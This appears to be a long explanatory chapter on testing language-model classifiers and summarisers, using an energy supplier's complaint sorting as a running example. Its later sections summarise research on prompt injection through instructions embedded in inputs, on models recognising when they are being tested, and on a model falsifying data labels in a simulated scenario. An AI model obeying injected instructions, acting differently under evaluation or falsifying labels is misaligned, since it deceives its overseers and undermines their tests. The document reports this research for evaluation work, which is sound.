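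*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) includes several examples that people could argue about. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to label 50 chat messages as positive, negative or neutral, with zero, one or several examples in the prompt. Accuracy was between 86% and 94%. Pass rates on metamorphic tests ranged from 74% to 94%, depending on the model, the prompt and the type of change.

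One failure looks like a real fault. Either GPT-4o or Gemini labelled "The traffic is heavy" negative but "She thinks the traffic is heavy" neutral. Another is much less clearly a fault. GPT-4o labelled "I'm really hungry" neutral and "I'm really starving" negative, which the researchers count as an error because the words are near synonyms. But starving is worse than being hungry, and a person might well label the messages as GPT-4o did. Similarly, one model changed its answer from negative to neutral when "complicated" became "complex" in a remark about software, but "complicated" is more often a criticism.

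With 50 messages, each disputed case moves the pass rate by two percentage points, so the supplier would have to read each failure before counting it. Its boiler test is fairly safe, since dizziness near a boiler can be a sign of carbon monoxide and should never make a complaint less urgent. Replacing "no heating" with "no hot water" is riskier, because the two phrases may describe different problems.

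### Tests for judge models

Whether a change should affect the answer also depends on what the model has to measure. Adding relevant detail to a summary should lower a score for brevity but may raise one for coverage, so a fixed list of tests can't suit both a model that judges brevity and one that judges coverage.

Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, had Claude Opus 5 write separate tests for five judges, which scored faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. For each judge, it wrote recipes that paired a change with its expected effect on the score. One recipe for the toxicity judge added a belittling remark without swear words, after which the toxicity score should not fall.

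A vote across three GPT-5.2 answers then determined whether the tests made sense. Of 133 recipes, 108 fitted what the judge was supposed to measure, and 77 of those also produced enough valid cases. Thirty-one of the 77 exposed at least one fault. An existing program with a fixed list of recipes produced 21 valid sets of tests. Ten of these exposed a fault, but none of the ten concerned professionalism or toxicity.

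Nobody checked the generated tests by hand, and each judge scored each text only once, so some of the 31 may be false alarms or chance fluctuations. As their one outside check, Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judge models by their pass rates on faithfulness and compared the ranking with one based on human labels. The rank correlation was 0.85 for the new tests and 0.10 for the fixed list. So although a pass rate is not an error rate, it can help someone choose between judges, provided the tests suit the job.

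### Being right every time

A model that passes a case once may fail it on the next attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

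Most of that drop follows from multiplying probabilities. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four out of four right 89% of the time (0.97^4). Each of the five best models got at least one of four attempts right in every family. Their failures were intermittent, so they are easy to miss when each question is asked only once.

Like other suites, the exam doesn't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Its questions were chosen partly because a failure would be surprising, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Misreading pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, but a program that sorts written complaints doesn't need to read pictures.

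Text-only tests can also produce unsteady results. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares the answers of 21 models to different wordings of the same school mathematics problems. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had solved in the original wording, and solved at least one rewording of 64% of the problems it had failed. These rewordings changed the question itself, whereas the experiments on paraphrased prompts described earlier changed the instructions around it.

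### Rerunning past failures

Editing a prompt to fix one fault may break something else, as happened with the rewritten hearsay prompt described earlier. A regression suite is a set of past failures and other important cases that a team reruns after every edit to see whether an old fault has returned.

hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide based on courses for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends building such a set from real use. Someone who knows the users reads about 100 varied records of what the system did and writes down everything that went wrong, continuing until new records reveal no new kinds of failure. The team adds further failures as it confirms them. The set often grows to 100 cases or more but should stay cheap enough to run often.

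The guide also warns that if a product passes every test, the tests are probably too easy, and suggests that a 70% pass rate may be more informative. This is reasonable advice for a suite meant to find new faults, but it suits a regression suite less well, because each failure there is a fault that somebody thought was fixed.

Random variation in the model's answers makes regression suites harder to interpret. If a suite has 40 cases and the model passes each of them 98% of the time, any run has a 55% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.98^40), even if the prompt hasn't changed. In repeated tests by Cho and colleagues, only 28% of failures occurred in all ten runs, and 38% occurred in five or fewer. The supplier would do better to run each case several times before and after an edit and compare the counts.

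Repeatedly editing the prompt to fix failed cases also fits it to the suite. Suppose the model classifies a complaint about a scorched socket as Other, and the supplier adds "Scorched sockets count as Safety" to the prompt. The case now passes, but the model may still misclassify a complaint about a melted plug or a buzzing fuse box. After a year of such edits, the prompt could contain 40 narrow rules and pass all 40 cases. This would be expected, because the suite has in effect become part of the development set.

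To find out whether the edit fixed the general fault, the supplier needs new cases of the same kind. A colleague who has not seen the new rule could write ten complaints about other electrical dangers. If the model misses four, the supplier can write a broader rule, but will then need ten more complaints to test it. The supplier still needs a random test set, because a rule that catches every electrical danger may also send ordinary complaints about meters to the Safety desk.

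### One failure and a full pass

A single failed case proves a fault, provided the expected answer is right, even if the case was not chosen at random. If the model files "The kitchen smells of gas" under Billing, the supplier knows its prompt can miss a plain report of a gas leak, however well the model did on the other cases.

Passing every case is much weaker evidence. If a model made no errors on 300 randomly chosen complaints, that would put an upper limit of about 1% on its failure rate, but 300 hand-picked complaints set no such limit. Passing those rules out only the faults the test writer thought of, in roughly the form tested. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the commercial products they tested correctly labelled sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but concluded only that the products were not unfair enough to fail such simple tests.

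They also invited the Microsoft team to test its own product, which the company had already checked against public and in-house collections and repeatedly corrected after customer complaints. In about five hours, the team thought of some 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many faults it had not known about.

In a separate experiment, 18 people with experience of language software each had two hours to find faults in the same model, which judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Those who worked without guidance found an average of 2.2 serious faults. Those who received a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. The unguided group mostly tested vocabulary and typing errors, and hardly any of them tried negation or the order of events.

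## When the inputs or the model change after testing

Even if the energy supplier tests its prompt on a large random sample and runs a careful test suite, the model may make more mistakes a few months later. The tests cover only one model and one prompt, on complaints from one period. Customers may start writing about other things, and the company that hosts the model may replace it with a newer version.

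### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs tested and the inputs met in use. If x is a text and y its correct label, their joint probability factorises in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Researchers classify shifts by the factor that changes.

- Covariate shift is a change in the texts, P(x), while the right label for any given text stays the same. For example, the supplier installs a new meter, and customers start quoting error codes that no earlier complaint contained.
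- Label shift is a change in the base rates, P(y). As the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it, P(x | y) stays constant, so the texts within each category look as they did before. For example, a stormy month doubles the share of complaints about power cuts, but each one reads like the old ones.
- Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so that the same text now deserves a different label. Another survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), gives the example of a word that used to express dislike and becomes slang for something good. An organisation can also cause this shift itself. If the supplier moves complaints about disconnected prepayment meters from Supply to Billing, its old reference labels for them become wrong overnight.

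After a concept shift, someone has to relabel the old test cases. The supplier also has to change the definition in its prompt, but that may not be enough if the new meaning conflicts with the label's name. After a covariate shift, the old cases are still correctly labelled but contain no evidence about the error codes, so the supplier needs new ones. The supplier can calculate the effect of a pure label shift from results it already has.

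### The same model at two base rates

Suppose a model detects a class with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and the class has base rate b. Precision is P(member | flagged), so by Bayes' rule:

P(member | flagged) = P(flagged | member) × P(member) / P(flagged)

The model flags 90% of members and 5% of non-members, so P(flagged) = 0.90b + 0.05(1 − b). This gives:

precision = 0.90b / (0.90b + 0.05(1 − b))

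accuracy = 0.90b + 0.95(1 − b)

If 20% of inputs belong to the class, precision is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. If 1% do, precision is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 inputs.

| Base rate | Members | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 94% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95% |

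Accuracy even rises slightly, because it approaches the specificity as non-members make up more of the inputs. Someone who tracked only accuracy would miss this problem, but staff who read the flagged items would find that about 85 of every 100 did not belong to the class. The model also flags 585 items when only 100 belong, though users can correct the total if they know the model's error rates.

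The base rate can differ between test and use even if nothing changes over time. Random sampling finds rare cases slowly, so the supplier might add old Safety complaints to its test set until they make up a fifth of it. That is a reasonable way to measure sensitivity, but the resulting precision applies only when a fifth of incoming complaints concern safety.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may not if the cases change along with the base rate. Suppose the supplier opens an emergency phone line for gas leaks. Written safety complaints become rarer, and most of those that remain are difficult, such as the rant that mentions a gas leak in its last line. If sensitivity fell to 0.60 as the base rate fell to 1%, precision would be about 11%, not 15%.

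### Scores that change with the date of the texts

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured how much a fixed model's score depends on when the test material was written. They tested 13 open models, six of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Their 12 datasets contain material dated between 1999 and 2025. The tasks include assigning scientific papers to one of 172 subjects from the title alone, assigning patents to technical classes, answering questions about the news, and summarising medical abstracts.

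The summarisation results provide little evidence about the quality of the summaries. A response scored 1 if it had exactly three bullet points and at most 50 words, and 0 otherwise, so the summaries could have become much less faithful to their sources without changing the score.

The researchers also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol and Luna, on two of the tasks. Both did better on questions about more recent news, but worse at working out which reference belonged in a gap in the text of more recent scientific papers. The models were the same for every year, so the inputs must have changed. The paper does not establish how. Newer scientific papers may have longer reference lists, which would give the models more candidates to choose from.

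The direction of change depends on the task, so no standard discount works for old scores. Thomas and colleagues instead forecast the next period's score from earlier ones. The table gives the average size of the forecast error for the 19 open models, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Forecast based on | Error for the next year | Error for the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier periods | 3.1 | 2.2 |
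| Latest period only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2, a forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Using only the latest year cut the error by about a third compared with averaging all the years, which is what a single benchmark score usually does. For months, exponential smoothing did better still. It updates a running estimate with each new score:

new estimate = a × latest score + (1 − a) × old estimate

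With a = 0.5, the latest month counts for half of the forecast, the month before for a quarter, and so on. Recent months therefore matter most, but one unusual month cannot determine the forecast on its own.

The supplier would probably gain less from discarding old results. Several of these datasets have 10,000 cases a year, so chance hardly affects a yearly score. If the supplier labels 200 complaints a year and the model is 90% accurate, chance gives each yearly score a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is as large as the average error from using the latest year. Averaging several years would reduce this chance variation.

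An old score does more harm when it leads someone to choose the wrong model. On the 172 subjects, choosing the model with the best average over all earlier years meant choosing Llama-3.1-70B in each of 11 years, although Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning did best in 10 of them. Llama's lead in the older papers kept its average ahead long after Qwen had overtaken it. This was the worst case Thomas and colleagues found. Across all the tasks, forecasts that accounted for time roughly halved the share of yearly choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

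One objection is that models may do well on old texts because they saw them, or discussions of them, in training. The researchers checked this with a separate set of coding problems. When they used only months after each model's training data ended, using the latest month still gave an error 39% smaller than using the average of earlier months. They did not run the same check on the classification tasks.

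### Testing on sources left out of development

Texts also differ according to who wrote them. Thomas and colleagues recall an early handwriting recognition contest run by NIST, in which census workers wrote the training samples and high-school students wrote the official test samples. Systems with error rates below 1% on held-back samples from the census workers did much worse on the students' samples. The computer scientist Yann LeCun later divided the data so that the training and test sets each included both groups but had no writers in common. A score on that version shows how well a system reads handwriting from new writers in those two groups, but not how well it would read handwriting from a third group.

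A tester can estimate performance on a new source by leaving whole sources out of prompt development. Suppose the supplier receives complaints by email, web form, letter and phone transcript. It writes its prompt and chooses its few-shot examples using three of these channels, scores the prompt on the fourth, and repeats this with each channel left out in turn. A random split would put all four channels in both the development and test sets, so a rule written to handle garbled phone transcripts would already be in the prompt when it was scored on the test transcripts.

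*When Benchmarks Lie*, a 2026 study of classifiers that detect malicious prompts, found that ordinary splits inflated AUC by 8.4 percentage points compared with leaving out whole datasets. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a malicious text above a harmless one. The study used probes trained on a model's internal numbers rather than prompted models. Prompts can also depend on their source, as the experiment with examples on other topics showed.

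The number of sources limits how precisely such a test can predict accuracy on a new one. Suppose the model scores 95%, 94%, 93% and 81% on the four channels, an average of about 91%. If scores vary between channels in a roughly normal way, a 95% prediction interval for a fifth channel would run from about 67% to beyond 100%. Labelling thousands more emails would not narrow the interval much, because there would still be only four channels.

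Which sources to leave out depends on how the texts vary. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared English requests that the public sent to OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. The average similarity was 0.54 between requests from different times and 0.05 between requests from different regions. A test on later requests from the same region would therefore have missed most of the variation.

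Their headline figure, an average loss of 73%, means that a small model trained on one group's requests lost, on average, 73% of direct comparisons with the same model trained on requests matching the test. It does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%. Nobody has shown losses of this kind for a large general model with a prompt.

### When the model behind the prompt changes

The supplier's prompt may stay the same for a year while the underlying model changes. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Fox, Robles and colleagues tested the effect of such changes by having two tools sort twelve school mathematics tasks by how much thinking they demand, then sort them again seven weeks later. Between the two tests, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash. The maker of the other tool, Coteach, does not publish its version changes.

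Gemini got seven tasks right both times, but three of the seven were different the second time. Coteach fell from nine correct tasks to six, losing four and gaining one. It returned to nine when the prompt included eight worked examples. Fox and colleagues conclude that Coteach had become substantially less capable and that examples could make up for the loss.

Twelve tasks cannot support either conclusion. Only the tasks whose result changed carry information about which version is better. If Coteach had not really changed, each of its five changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur 37.5% of the time:

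2 × (5 + 1) / 2⁵ = 0.375

The recovery, with three gains and no losses, would occur by chance 25% of the time. The usual 5% threshold would have required at least six tasks to change, all in the same direction, so Coteach would have had to fall from nine to three. The researchers also changed the file format of the instructions when they added the examples, so even a clear recovery would have had two possible causes. Some answers might also have changed on a second run with the same version.

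Larger studies confirm that new versions can change the answers a great deal. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave different models the same prompts to grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answers a search query. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, the share of grades that matched the human ones fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one of two collections. Across both collections, 28% of grades went from right to wrong, and the totals imply that about 7% went from wrong to right.

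With a different prompt, which broke the judgement into a list of questions, the same switch to the newer model raised the share of matching grades from 39.0% to 45.1%. The supplier therefore can't rely on a general ranking of models to predict how an update will affect results from its own prompt.

Smaller updates did less damage. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, 2.3% of grades went from right to wrong. Repeated runs of the same Gemini version gave almost identical totals, but individual grades could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out, so some of the 2.3% may be ordinary variation between runs.

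An update can also shift all the answers in the same direction. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. All five of the version changes studied shifted the average score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, although its correlation with human scores was slightly higher (0.53 against 0.51). A school with a fixed pass mark would have failed many more pupils after the update, and checking only the correlation would not have revealed the drop in scores.

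*Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) reports that GPT-4's average accuracy on 14 text classification tasks rose by only 0.7 percentage points when the researchers repeated the tasks six months later. An average can hide changes in individual answers, as Gemini's seven out of twelve did, but this result counts against the idea that hosted models steadily get worse.

A model can also change without users knowing, while its name stays the same. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded the next-token probabilities. They identified 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per model per year of observation. Of these, 34 affected models whose parameters are public, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none in the 19 models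 hosted by OpenAI. The method costs about 14 cents a year per model, but it works only where the host returns probabilities. It also cannot show whether a change came from the model or the hardware, or whether it made any answer worse.

To find that out, the supplier has to rerun its own cases. In Sunkavalli's data, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest, of 19 points, took about 100 essays. Detecting rare label changes takes more cases. If an update turns 2.3% of correct answers into errors across all complaints, a fixed set of 100 complaints has about a 10% chance of containing none of those errors. The supplier would also have to rerun the cases before the old version becomes unavailable, as one of Sunkavalli's models did during the study.

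Testers have no reliable way to identify the answers most likely to have become wrong, so they cannot safely save work by rechecking only those. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried measures such as the new model's confidence and the distance between the two versions' probabilities. The best measure depended on the task and the update. They tested small open models on exam questions, mathematics and programming, not on sorting texts.

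### Equal scores and different behaviour

Two systems can have the same test score and still behave differently on other inputs, because the test cases don't distinguish between the rules the systems follow. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. They compare it to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 has many solutions, so knowing the sum doesn't tell you what x and y are.

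Suppose every Safety complaint in the supplier's test set mentions gas. With prompt A, the model applies the Safety label to complaints that describe danger to people, while with prompt B it applies the label to complaints that mention gas. Both prompts score 95%, so the supplier can't tell from the scores that A is the better choice. If complaints about scorched sockets later make up a tenth of the total, and the model labels all of them correctly with A and none with B, those complaints alone will put A 10 percentage points ahead in overall accuracy.

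D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data reward the wrong rule. A skin-cancer classifier, for instance, learned to rely on the ink that doctors drew around suspicious marks. Any system trained to score well on those pictures would tend to pick up the same fault. With underspecification, a good rule scores as well as a bad one, and which one the system learns depends on chance. The researchers showed this by training systems that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start. These systems scored similarly on ordinary test sets but differently on tests aimed at particular behaviours.

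People who use a general model do not train it, but they face the same problem when they choose among prompts or versions by score and several tie. A prompt can also leave some behaviour unspecified. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for code explanations, travel advice and product descriptions, then left half of each task's requirements out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met an omitted requirement more than 98% of the time.

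After an update, a model was less likely to keep meeting a requirement if the prompt didn't state it. The rate at which the model met an unstated requirement fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, nearly twice as often as for a stated one. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May 2024 version to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. If the supplier's summaries of engineers' reports begin with any danger to people even though the prompt doesn't ask for this, the supplier should add the requirement to the prompt and test for it.

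The supplier can also look for underspecification by running two equally good prompts on new complaints. Like metamorphic tests, this doesn't require labels. The complaints that get different outputs from the two prompts are good ones to label next.

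## Failures that come from the model's generality

Prompts that score the same on a test can differ on new complaints, partly because the model can do far more than the task requires. A classifier trained on the supplier's old complaints would have learned little beyond how their wording relates to four labels. A general model also stores facts about many people and places, can produce a plausible answer to almost any question, and follows instructions. The prompt makes the model likely to perform the supplier's task but removes none of these abilities, and they can cause errors that an ordinary test set is unlikely to reveal.

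### Answering from memory

Suppose the historian with a thousand letters wants to know how often the writers mention their own occupation. In one letter, Charles Darwin writes only about a garden, so the right label is "not stated". But the model is likely to choose "naturalist", because Darwin's name often appears near words like that in the text it learned from. That label is wrong even though Darwin was a naturalist, because the historian is counting what the letters contain. Instructing the model to use only the letter makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

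Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, measured how often this happens, using the names of 995 people with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. They wrote short texts about an ordinary person and inserted either a famous name or a control, such as an invented name or one that shared only the surname. Some texts contradicted the famous person's real details, for instance by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others mentioned only a hobby. Three models had to label the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender from the text alone, and answer "cannot determine" if the text didn't indicate them.

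No model gave the label it had learned for a famous person when the text contradicted that label. When the text gave no details about occupation, age or country, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered "cannot determine" for all three. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered occupation for 17.0% of the famous names and for none of the invented ones. For example, it classified Sheryl Crow as an entertainer from a text about long walks and a vegetable garden.

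Luna gave 359 definite occupations, ages and countries for famous names in these texts. The texts supported none of them, but 354 (98.6%) were true of the famous person and would have passed a check against an encyclopedia. People who label the same texts may also miss the error, since they may recognise the name.

Wang and Song also tried adding a sentence to the prompt. One version warned that the answers would be checked against experts' labels and that inaccurate annotators would be removed from the project. Another promised a bonus for every definite label. The table shows how many percentage points more often Luna gave the remembered label for a famous name than for an invented one.

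| Attribute | Standard prompt | With the warning | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age bracket | 14.9 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

A user might well add such a warning to make the model more careful, but with Luna it made the problem worse. The warning is an instruction to be accurate, but it doesn't specify that accuracy means agreement with the text.

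Two simple changes to the procedure reduced all three standard figures to zero. One was a reminder that the person in the text might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. The other was to replace every name with a placeholder. In texts that indicated the person's gender, the reminder lowered Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7%. Placeholders raised it to 100%, because Luna could tell the gender from the pronouns in these texts.

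All three models recognised more than 92% of the famous names, so a model can have the knowledge without using it. The texts were short and artificial, and the people in them unusually famous, so 17% is not an estimate for a real archive. The historian can measure the problem directly by taking letters that don't mention an occupation, replacing the writer's name with an invented one and running the prompt on both versions. If the label regularly changes with the name, the model is using the name as evidence.

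Summaries may have the same problem, though Wang and Song did not test them. If an engineer's report names a meter with a well-known defect, the model might add the defect to the summary even if the report doesn't mention it. Because the defect is real, a reviewer would catch the addition only by checking the summary against the report.

### Missing inputs and inputs that fit no category

If a fault in the supplier's web form deletes a customer's message, the prompt ends at "Complaint:". The model should respond that there is no complaint, but the prompt requires a category name, and constrained decoding may permit nothing else. A trained classifier would also label an empty message, but a general model that has to write a summary can make a worse error by inventing a complaint.

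OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* attributes such answers to scoring that rewards guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − c(1 − p)

If a test doesn't penalise wrong answers, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and declining scores 0, guessing helps only when the chance of being right is above one half. Most published rankings use accuracy, which doesn't penalise wrong answers. On a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it made nearly three times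 as many errors.

OpenAI also tested how models handle missing input by removing every chart from a set of questions about scientific charts. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI's earlier o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes the reduction to training in which the company removed important content from some requests, disabled tools in others, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The test with missing charts closely resembles that training. On a broader collection of unanswerable questions, GPT-5 identified 53% of those it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. This improvement is much smaller than the one on the chart test, which suggests that a model can learn to report a missing picture without becoming good at noticing other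 kinds of missing information.

An input can also be complete and still fit none of the categories. Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026), in *Prompting for the Unknown*, tested this with short requests to banks and virtual assistants. They left some categories out of the prompts, so the correct label for requests in those categories was "unknown". The prompts included a few labelled examples and an instruction to answer "unknown" if unsure. Four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters classified each request, and the researchers compared their majority vote with that of three classifiers trained on a few examples per category.

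| Requests | Prompted models correct | Trained classifiers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Category available | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Category left out | 42.0% | 38.0% |

The trained classifiers did slightly worse, so generality is not the only cause. Still, a user might expect a model that can interpret the word "unknown" to apply it reliably, but these models missed more than half of the cases. The task was hard because the missing categories resembled the available ones. For example, a request about an expiring bank card looks much like one about a lost card. A message on a completely different subject would probably be easier to reject.

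A test set that contains only requests from the listed categories would not reveal the problem. If a fifth of the requests in deployment belonged to no listed category, overall accuracy would be about 83% (0.8 × 92.9 + 0.2 × 42.0) rather than 93%.

Asking in a separate prompt whether a request was an outlier caught more of the requests that fit no category, but also rejected more that did fit one. The wording can therefore shift the balance between missing outliers and rejecting valid requests. For example, Consult rarely used "Other" and often chose "No Reason Given" instead.

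The supplier can run a similar experiment with complaints it has already labelled. It could remove the Supply category from the prompt, rerun the complaints labelled Supply and count how many the model files under Other. It should also test a blank message, a message that breaks off after the greeting and a job application sent to the wrong address. The permitted answers need to include one that fits these inputs, such as "No complaint", or the model cannot get them right.

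### Instructions inside the input

The supplier's program joins its instructions and the customer's complaint into one sequence of tokens. The model computes the next token from the whole sequence, and instruction training has made it likely to follow instructions in that sequence. Labels and markers can indicate where the complaint begins, but they are also tokens and only change probabilities, so the model may still follow an instruction in the complaint. Security researchers call this prompt injection when someone puts the instruction there on purpose. Misleading words can also fool a trained classifier, but it can't follow instructions.

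Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for embedded instructions on real web pages and tested whether models obeyed them. They took 100 pages, each with a different embedded instruction, and gave each page to 13 models in four formats, asking for a summary. People read all 5,200 outputs. When the pages were in plain text, the models followed the embedded instruction in 3.9% of runs overall, and the small models did so in 8.0%. Across all formats, the two closed-source models followed the embedded instruction in 5 of their 800 runs.

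The rates were lower when the models received the page's code, at 1.1%, or the full response from the web server, at 0.2%. The code may have helped by showing that the instruction was hidden from human readers. But these inputs were so long that models failed to produce a usable answer in 20.3% and 25.8% of runs respectively, which partly explains the low rates. In six runs, a model pointed out the embedded instruction and followed it anyway.

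Deliberate attacks can succeed far more often. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), they worked in 59.0% of trials on customs classification and 64.0% on hazard classification, mostly with small or older models. Against the most resistant model, they worked in only 10.7% of trials across all tasks.

A random test set is a poor measure of this risk. Khodayari and colleagues found embedded instructions on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about 8 in a million, so a random sample of 200 pages would almost certainly contain none. The past rate also doesn't reliably predict the future rate, because people have more reason to insert instructions once they know a model reads the text. The researchers cite a Google report that malicious instructions on web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

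The supplier can test for this failure by adding harmless instructions to labelled complaints and checking that the labels stay the same. For summaries, someone has to check that the model still summarised the complaint. Passing such a test shows only that the model resisted the instructions tried, and an attacker can try many. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore reports an estimate by the security company Gray Swan of the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The estimate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests involved models that could write code and operate other software, so the rates don't apply directly to a complaints classifier.

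Restricting the output limits the damage that an instruction in a complaint can do. If the program accepts only four category names, the worst result is a wrong category, though that would still matter if it sent a gas leak complaint to the Billing desk. In a summary, the same kind of instruction could change any sentence.

### Recognising a test

Test questions often differ from ordinary inputs. They may be unusually tidy, involve invented companies or repeat well-known exam questions. A general model has learned from text that includes many tests and discussions of tests, so it can recognise these signs much as it recognises the genre of a text. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model answers differently when an input looks like a test, its score may not reflect how it behaves in use.

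Models can often distinguish tests from real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models told records of the two apart much better than chance.

OpenAI checked the reasoning that GPT-6 Astra wrote before answering for signs that it recognised it was being tested. In a simulation built from 54,218 coding tasks set by OpenAI staff, 9.6% of Astra's runs showed such signs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original records of those tasks, which came from several models. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found signs in 41.1% of its runs with Astra at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Because of these rates and its limited testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour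 it saw were not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

A model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to show a marker behaviour when its input looked like a test, and trained not to mention tests in its reasoning. Counting such mentions would therefore miss that model's recognition of tests.

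It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one experiment in which researchers trained a model to do so, and another in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The first shows that recognition can change behaviour, but the second suggests that the effect is usually weak in models that weren't trained to have it.

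None of these measurements concerns ordinary classification or summarisation. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) compares school mathematics problems with real chats. The closest case is a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, in which Apollo checked whether models falsified data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. A model can therefore produce false labels for reasons other than misreading the data, but this was an unusual scenario designed to look for deception.

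Wang and Song's warning that labels would be checked comes closest to showing directly how signs of a test affect classification. It raised Luna's rate of unsupported occupations by 8.7 points, so such signs can make a model's labels worse as well as better. But the warning also threatened a penalty, which may have caused the change. To isolate the effect, the supplier could run the same labelled complaints with and without a neutral note that they are part of a test, and compare the answers.

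### What live inputs can and cannot rule out

Random sampling from live inputs avoids much of this problem. Suppose the model processes every complaint as usual, and the supplier picks 200 of its answers at random afterwards to check. The choice cannot have affected answers that already existed, so:

P(wrong | checked) = P(wrong)

Nothing in a complaint could have indicated that someone would check it, so even a model that is very good at recognising tests could not have treated the checked complaints differently. They are a fair sample of the period's complaints and of the model's behaviour on them. A prepared test set does not guarantee this, even if its cases look realistic to a person.

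But the sample covers only conditions that occurred during that period. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to treat any interaction with a particular fictional company as a test and to write its code differently there. A model's behaviour could also depend on a date or a product name. If a model classified correctly until a complaint mentioned a meter that goes on sale in 2028, testing it on a million complaints from 2026 would not reveal the problem. The supplier could write test complaints about the new meter if it knew the name, but it can't list every possible condition. Researchers built the known examples on purpose, so those examples show that training can produce such behaviour but not how common it is.

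The sample would also miss an ordinary fault of this form, such as misfiling every complaint about the new meter because its name resembles an unrelated product's.

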